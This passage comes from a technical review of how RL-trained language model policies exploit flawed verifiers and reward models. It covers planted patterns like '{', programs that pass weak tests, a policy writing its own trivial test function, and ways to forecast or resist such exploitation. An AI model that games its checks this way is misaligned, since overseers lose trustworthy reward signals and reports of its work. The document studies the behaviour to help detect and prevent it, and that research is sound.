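| Propensity | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.379 | Not applicable |

Overall accuracy gives all 14 patterns in a run the same score, so it can only help predict which runs will have any exploitation. On the published counts, a measure that predicted this perfectly but scored all patterns in a run the same would reach an AUROC of only about 0.86. Overall accuracy's AUROC is below 0.5 because the most accurate judges weren't consistently the safest. The policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues' study (accuracy 0.979) in all three runs on hard problems, but its base model (0.933) in only one.

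The base model accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and the fine-tuned model on 63%. In the one run where the policy exploited the base model, a heavily planted pattern had raised exposure above 1.92, the lowest value at which the use of any pattern rose sharply in the main runs. This fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that their policy was too weak to exploit the base model.

Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate is clearest when they give different predictions. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded their predictions before training. In one run, the policy wrote a false claim of authority 2.13% of the time and a false assertion of proof 0.59% of the time. The judge accepted 61% of the authority claims and 90% of the proof assertions, so their exposures were 3.33 and 1.35. The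 policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60. The forecast had been step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and every onset fell within its forecast window.

### Hard problems and later takeovers

Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The reason lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

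$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. Training therefore reinforces an accepted "{" much more strongly when the judges accept few other answers.

Rejected attempts at a pattern also affect training. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Luo and colleagues found a similar condition for robot failures. A pattern with a 63% acceptance rate would be reinforced on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate in their formula with the pattern's expected advantage, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

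*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes the same pattern in controlled arithmetic tasks. The loss of accuracy increased with the product of a wrongly rewarded feature's advantage and how often the policy initially produced that feature. Rewarding the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while rewarding the opening "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. Policies didn't exploit a feature that earned the false reward only half the time.

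Exposure predicts the start of exploitation better than its later course. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern took off after the first, and the judge accepted the second more often each time. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches that pattern's rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, "{" took off at step 40 in two runs, but "Thought process:" had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. The false-positive rate may therefore matter more in long runs, provided the policy keeps producing the pattern.

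Blocking a flaw doesn't stop exploitation either. In each of four repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected one pattern, and the policy exploited another. Exposure identified the first pattern in three of the four runs.

These results come from training one 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. Planting was necessary to produce any exploitation, and the researchers already knew which 14 patterns to look for. A larger policy might find a flaw that no one has listed, and the forecast would not include that flaw's exposure.

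### Errors that policies make on their own

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a similar forecast without planting any errors. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from a small coding model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed a much larger set of extra tests. This share predicted on which tasks training with the original tests would reward programs that fail the extra ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80. The correlations for two other model families were 0.81 and 0.70.

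Yet the policy didn't learn to produce more of these programs. They made up 14.5% of rewarded answers (averaged over tasks) in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. After 400 steps, a policy trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks than one trained on the extra tests, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most groups that contain a passing program include at least one correct one, which earns the same reward as the wrong programs that pass, so GRPO doesn't favor the wrong ones. A wrong program also usually works on only one task, whereas "{" can work on every mathematics problem, which may explain why only "{" spread. The extra tests have faults too. Zhang examined the 2,821 suspect programs in the first model family and found that only about 48% were clearly wrong. The audit can locate mistaken rewards in advance, but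 it doesn't predict how much harm they will do.

### Searching for unknown flaws

Fuzzing, a standard way to test software with many generated inputs, can look for flaws beyond a fixed list. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to programs that verify mathematics answers, tool calls and code. Each verifier had a buggy version and a stricter one, and any answer that only the buggy version accepted was a candidate exploit.

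The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The mathematics verifier, for example, accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct, even if the final answer was wrong. Requiring a marked final answer cut the accepted errors from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. The stricter verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers in the test, but the test covered only the kinds of error that Ray thought to generate.

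Ray also tested math-verify, a verifier used in practice. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that the test counted as wrong. All ten gave the correct value in the text but not in the required final-answer format, so some developers might consider them correct.

A simple search found an exploit in the buggy mathematics verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials and within four queries in all of them. But the search chose from a prepared list of answers, many of them exploits. Ray inserted the bugs deliberately and didn't train a language model, so the experiment measures how easily a search can find an exploit in that list, not how often a policy would produce one. Combining fuzzing with samples from the policy would measure that frequency too.

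### Predicting when exploitation takes over

A forecast from the starting policy leaves out the settings of the training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the first training step at which at least half of a policy's answers exploit a known flaw. In one programming environment, for example, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own trivially easy test function. Policies that cheated more often at the start didn't always reach the 50% threshold sooner.

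SimHack is a small simulator fitted to completed training runs. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, cheat or do neither. It draws answers from those probabilities, calculates their relative rewards as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities for every problem, because successful cheating on one problem can make cheating on others more likely. The researchers estimated these effects from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated training a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of settings.

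The predicted median onset of exploitation was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the eight combinations had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Using five actual runs of each combination to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies considerably between identical runs. Exploitation began earlier with more answers per problem and when training started with easy problems.

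Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to select four orderings of the training problems. In real training with these orderings, exploitation became dominant, on average, 96.6% later than with four standard orderings. The comparison didn't include any hand-designed orderings that the simulator had ranked low, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the simulator's choice rather than the designs themselves. SimHack also requires earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that already recognises the cheating. It can help a developer choose training settings, but it can't reveal whether an untested reward model has an unknown flaw.

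### What the training record can't reveal

A developer who skips these probes cannot rely only on watching for trouble during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that the training record alone is not enough. Their analysis covers pass-or-fail verifiers that accept every right answer and some wrong ones.

Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B. In one possible world both are right, and in another B is wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the policy receives the same updates and produces the same answers with the same probabilities. Let $L$ be the complete record of prompts, answers, rewards and internal quantities such as gradients. Then

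$$P(L\mid\text{A and B are right})=P(L\mid\text{only A is right}),$$

and no monitor that uses only $L$ can detect the error. If the developer knows that one kind is wrong but not which, the record doesn't settle that either. Nor can any correction based on it guarantee fewer wrong answers without fewer right ones, because the same correction would do the opposite if A and B changed places.

Rising reward doesn't show that a policy's answers are correct either. In an experiment with a small language model, Moya and colleagues used a verifier that checked only the last two digits of a longer answer. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

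This argument doesn't count against probing, because each of the probes above uses information that the verifier lacks. Arunkumar and colleagues computed the true reward, Lyu and colleagues knew that "{" was not a solution, and Zhang ran additional tests. The proofs also concern guarantees that must hold for every possible pattern of errors, so a warning sign such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, which needs no stronger judge, may still work for the errors that occur in practice. However, no one can confirm this from the training record.

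Moya and colleagues also designed a correction that uses outside labels. During training, an auditor checks some of the accepted answers, and the correction steers the policy away from those the auditor finds wrong. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%. The auditor kept checking new answers as the policy changed. The theorem behind the method assumes that the audited set includes every accepted error the policy produces during training. Probes written before training are unlikely to meet that condition.

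## Does training on hard negatives make a reward model harder to exploit?

Most comparisons so far involve reward models that differ in several ways at once. A better base model, for example, could raise a reward model's test accuracy and also make it harder to exploit, without either causing the other. In a cleaner experiment, a researcher would train two reward models from the same base, give only one of them extra pairs of nearly identical answers, and optimise a policy against each. If the extra pairs raised accuracy on new minimal pairs and reduced exploitation, that would be much stronger evidence that this accuracy predicts exploitability. No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

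### Finding hard negatives

The wrong answers in such pairs are hard negatives. The term comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar items similar internal representations. Each training step uses an item (the anchor), a positive that belongs with it and some negatives that don't. The model learns little from random negatives because it can usually tell them from the anchor already. Developers of search systems therefore mine hard negatives by running the current system on a query and collecting its highest-ranked wrong results.

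Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, made the hardness adjustable. They give a candidate $x^-$ with natural frequency $p(x^-)$ the weight

$$q_\beta(x^-)\propto e^{\beta f(x)^\top f(x^-)}\,p(x^-),$$

where $f$ turns an item into its representation and $f(x)^\top f(x^-)$ measures the candidate's similarity to the anchor $x$. At $\beta=0$ every candidate keeps its natural frequency. At $\beta=2$, an increase of 1 in similarity multiplies the weight by about 7.4.

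Hard negatives have more influence on training because they produce larger gradients. With the Bradley-Terry loss, if the chosen answer leads the rejected one by $\Delta$ points, the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\sigma(-\Delta)$. This is 0.018 for a lead of four points, 0.5 for a tie and 0.88 when the rejected answer leads by two points. The gradient for a tied pair is therefore about 28 times as large as for a pair with a four-point lead.

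The same effect favours wrong labels. Robinson and colleagues point out that the candidates closest to the anchor are also the most likely to belong with it, so the hardest "negatives" are often false ones. They subtract an estimate of what false negatives contribute, but the correction is approximate, and the best level of hardness is a compromise between harder negatives and fewer false ones. Preference pairs have the same problem. Suppose 2% of the pairs have the wrong label, and a reward model identifies the truly better answer 90% of the time regardless of the label. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the label, 15.5% of them will be mislabelled, and training on those mislabelled pairs will undo correct judgements.

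In *RePair*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by checking each negative before using it. They collect the highest-ranked wrong matches from a system that matches images with captions, have a language model discard any that are actually valid, and edit the rest just enough to make them correct. In one example, a query about a girl in a red shirt returned a picture with the right girl but the wrong type of swing, so the edit changes only the swing. The original and the edited version form a minimal pair whose wrong member is a mistake the system made. This method gave better retrieval than comparable methods while using 107,000 synthetic examples, 26% to 75% fewer than they used. A similar procedure could start from a policy's wrong answers, which would avoid planted errors that no policy makes.

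### Gains on benchmarks

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built 8,504 pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, so a reward model can't learn them by rewarding polish. In 3,062 of the pairs, the wrong answer is GPT-4's response to a similar but different instruction, as in LLMBar. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a specified fault, such as a false statement or a missing part. The researchers then discarded pairs that two judges both got right.

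A judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on 268,000 ordinary examples, scored 66.3% on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs with misleading wrong answers. With the new pairs added to its training data, it scored 85.0%. Park and colleagues also used the pairs to improve FsfairX, the reward model that chose mainly by length in RM-Bench's chat domain, and its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs rose substantially. But GPT-4 or Claude wrote all the wrong answers in the new pairs, so a judge could also raise its score by marking down those models' style.

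DynaCF uses edits that change only style, and it doesn't train on them as pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues rewrite the presentation of the chosen answer and measure how far its lead over the rejected answer moves. The average movement, plus a penalty if the preference flips, is the pair's sensitivity $s$, and the pair's weight in the loss becomes

$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s).$$

If a chosen answer leads by 0.8 and plainer formatting cuts the lead to 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the pair counts for 40% of its usual weight. For a reward model with 4 billion parameters, this weighting raised hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% and left easy accuracy almost unchanged (91.3% and 91.1%). The gain depended on measuring sensitivity repeatedly during training. Measuring it only once, before training, reduced hard accuracy to 38.5%, which is lower than with ordinary training.

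In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first identify which traits a reward model favors. They use a language model to suggest a trait that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. They then add the trait to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and accept the explanation if the scores move as expected. To debias the reward model, they write traits unrelated to quality into rejected answers and train the model to keep scoring the better answer higher. These edits also change only style. *RewardExplainer* reports better results on tests of reward hacking with little loss of general ability.

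*HARVE* (2026) avoids retraining altogether. It uses a few matched pairs of good and "hacked" answers to find directions in the reward model's internal state that go with hacking. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, and $w$ is the vector that turns the internal state into a score, the edited vector is

$$w' = w-UU^\top w.$$

Across eight reward models, this improved robustness to hacked answers more than fine-tuning did. But a policy may still find just as many errors to exploit in a reward model that scores better on fixed pairs, so the studies that also optimised a policy against their reward models are more informative.

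### Selecting answers with the improved models

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes its negatives from other prompts. For each prompt, it adds pairs in which one of the prompt's own answers beats a borrowed answer, and pairs of two borrowed answers labelled as ties. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. Borrowed answers are irrelevant to the prompt but can be just as long and polished as the prompt's own, so length and polish no longer predict which answer wins. The added pairs therefore test relevance and vary style at random, but they don't isolate small errors.

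Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose sharply on Chat Hard (51.5% to 65.6%) but fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%). The researchers then used the ordinary reward model and the new one (RRM) to optimise Gemma-2-9b-it on chat prompts. A language model compared the results with GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Optimisation | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
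|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Selecting from 64 samples instead of 8 raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15.1 points with RRM. The larger gain with RRM is what we would expect from a less exploitable reward model. The advantage is much smaller without the length correction, so most of it probably comes from a weaker preference for length. In another test, the researchers planted a flaw by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in training. The ordinary reward model then selected answers with that opening more often than RRM did.

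*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that is closer to training on minimal pairs. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Crome also places two answers under an unrelated prompt and labels them as a tie, which discourages the reward model from relying on style. It keeps only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

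Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% for a Bradley-Terry model built on Gemma-2-9B, and from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model that reads both answers together and picks one. The variant trained on quality edits without tied pairs was the weakest version of Crome. This result fits the correctness-and-style model, in which a minimal pair tests sensitivity to errors but doesn't limit the reward for style.

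Srivastava and colleagues do offer a theoretical argument that quality edits can be enough. In an idealised setting with $k$ real qualities, $\ell$ irrelevant features and $m$ edited pairs, part of the error in the learned reward shrinks like

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}},$$

so even thousands of irrelevant features would add little. But the proof assumes that changing a quality never changes style, and it uses a constraint that favours setting unneeded weights to zero. Ordinary reward-model training has no such constraint, and making an answer clearer often changes its length.

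GPT-4 also judged the answers that Crome and an ordinary reward model selected from the same policy. Crome's choice won 28.1% of best-of-4 comparisons and lost 13.9%, with the rest tied. At best-of-32 it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases, so the gap widened only because there were fewer ties. This result shows a steady advantage, not growing resistance as selection gets stronger. A safety test gives better evidence of growing resistance. A smaller share of harmful prompts obtained a harmful answer with Crome than with the other reward models, and the difference grew as $n$ increased, while refusals of harmless prompts were about equally common.

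### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

A different approach is to train the reward model to ignore edits that shouldn't matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts by measuring how sensitive reward models are to such edits, applying 28 kinds of rewrite to RewardBench. Some are mild, such as paraphrases, typos and spaces around punctuation. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. None should change which answer is better, although the researchers can't guarantee this for every automatic paraphrase.

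The best reward models of the time often lost many points of accuracy when the pairs were rewritten, and some fell below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, right answers always put the result in a box and wrong ones put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping these formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Among seven models that give numerical scores, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

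Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on answers with known scores $s$, adding a penalty when an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ scored differently:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,\qquad \alpha=10.$$

The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and on all the rewritten ones.

| Category | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, rewritten | With penalty, original | With penalty, rewritten |
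|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category but raised it on rewritten pairs in every category except safety. Adding the paraphrases as more training examples helped less. The researchers then selected answers with best-of-64 and fine-tuned a policy on them. A language-model judge preferred the results from the penalised reward model in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons.

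A developer who chose by accuracy on the original pairs would therefore have picked the worse reward model. This supports testing for reliance on presentation, but it doesn't specifically support using minimal pairs, because the penalty gives the model no new information about errors. The result is also a single comparison at one level of selection. Without a curve of gold reward, we can't tell whether the penalised model would withstand stronger selection or was simply better at choosing at that level.

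### Training against an attacker

The strongest evidence on exploitation comes from negatives that a policy finds by itself. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model, $r_1$, scores highly and another, $r_2$, scores poorly. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

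where $T(x)$ is the average score of the initial policy's answers to the prompt and $C$ makes failure to reach it costly. A large disagreement between the two reward models proved to be a good sign of low quality. On the attacker's answers, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with gold reward, compared with −0.05 on ordinary answers.

The attacker found different weaknesses in three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave them to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack worked on 100%, 83% and 79% of the examples they checked, respectively. None of these answers is a small edit of a good one, and few people writing minimal pairs would think to include them.

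Bukharin and colleagues repair reward models with a method they call Adv-RM. They paired about 1,000 successful attacks with better-than-average ordinary answers and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They then tested Adv-RM by using reinforcement learning to train policies built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one experiment, the proxy reward models were trained on labels from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which served as the gold reward. Over three runs, the policies trained with Adv-RM reached a slightly higher peak in gold reward and lost little of it afterwards.

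In a second experiment with human preference data, three other models judged the policies. Those trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. RRM also did well, but training with Adv-RM was more stable.

The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0% after adversarial training. A reward model can therefore become much harder to exploit while its accuracy on a general test hardly changes. The researchers didn't measure accuracy on minimal pairs, so it's unclear whether a finer test would have detected the difference. Including more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too alike. The method also misses any answer that both reward models overrate, and two rounds take three times as much computing as ordinary training.

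### Edited captions against curated pairs

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tested edits that changed only one word in reward models that judge text about images. They took captions from the web and changed one fact, so that two brown horses beside a red fence might end up beside a blue one. Other edits shuffled clauses or borrowed text from another caption. Using simple rules, they generated 22,000 pairs of original and edited captions in ten seconds. They then trained only a linear layer, which turns the internal state of a frozen vision-language model into a score.

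With 15,000 pairs, training on the edits gave accuracy 3 to 4 points higher than training on RLAIF-V, a curated preference set, on one benchmark and 2 to 5 points higher on another. This is probably because editing holds the author and style fixed. When Li and colleagues trained on human captions against captions written by the policy, accuracy was only 36%, and the reward model scored captions with more invented objects higher. However, the edits may only have an advantage when the model is frozen, since training the whole model on the curated pairs raised its accuracy by 11 points.

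The edits didn't prevent the reward models from relying on length. Two thirds of the edited captions were exactly as long as the original, and the rest were about 5% shorter. Training on pairs that don't differ in length doesn't push a model's reward for length toward zero. On a set of safety questions where length largely decides the outcome, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model 19%, because the two models favoured opposite lengths.

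The choice of edits also determined what the reward model learned. If $d$ is the difference between the internal states for the original and edited captions, the ideal weights for the linear layer satisfy, for a simple penalty on large weights,

$$w\propto\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta w^\top d)\,d\big].$$

The weights point along the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, weighted toward pairs that the model still gets wrong. Li and colleagues trained two models on separate groups of edits, one of which was much easier for an image-matching program to detect. The models scored 59.7% and 60.3% on a general benchmark, but one was 6.4 points more accurate at judging invented details and the other was 6.6 points more accurate at judging reasoning.

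Higher accuracy didn't lead to better selection. In best-of-16 on image captions, the models trained on edits chose captions that mentioned absent objects about as often as the policy's most probable caption did. Selecting perfectly would have cut the rate to 6–9%. The researchers then trained the linear layer on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checks. The resulting model reduced the rate by 5.1 percentage points, although its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a standard test, was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two models trained on edits.

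This is the most direct evidence against the simple version of the claim, because learning from near-identical pairs raised benchmark accuracy without improving the chosen captions. But best-of-16 is fairly weak optimisation, and the same measure of absent objects was used to label the captions and judge the result, which favours the model trained on the policy's errors. For image generation, a similar change raised the share of selected images that passed an automatic check by 5.4 points over random choice, but an automatic checker was again used for both labelling and evaluation.

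### Can the pairs still serve as a test?

High accuracy on one kind of pair is weak evidence about exploitability once a developer has trained on that kind. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings, and every one reached at least 99.5% on pairs like those in training. Choosing among them by accuracy on other data changed the benchmark result by only 0.03 percentage points. Training on captions from unrelated images produced 99% accuracy on such pairs, but the model then did worse on the benchmark than its untrained base. A reward model can also learn traces of the editing process, as Kaushik and colleagues found with revised film reviews.

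Improvement on types of edit that were absent from training is more convincing. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, but the average drop in accuracy from other rewrites of Chat Hard pairs shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9. The drop from paraphrases themselves barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4, so the gain doesn't come from memorising one kind of rewrite. Srivastava and colleagues also improved accuracy on reWordBench without training on its rewrites. To keep a test useful, a developer could reserve whole types of error, written by a different model or person, instead of a random share of the training pairs.

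Even a fresh set of pairs may predict exploitability less well after such training. Suppose that ordinary reward models that detect small errors also tend to reward length less. Accuracy on minimal pairs would then predict exploitation partly through that association. Training on minimal pairs could raise accuracy but leave the preference for length intact, as the edited captions did. A developer would need to test separately how much the retrained model rewards style, and repeat the search for exploits against it. Bukharin and colleagues repeated the search in each round, but a failed search doesn't show that the model has no weaknesses, and a policy trained for longer might find one.
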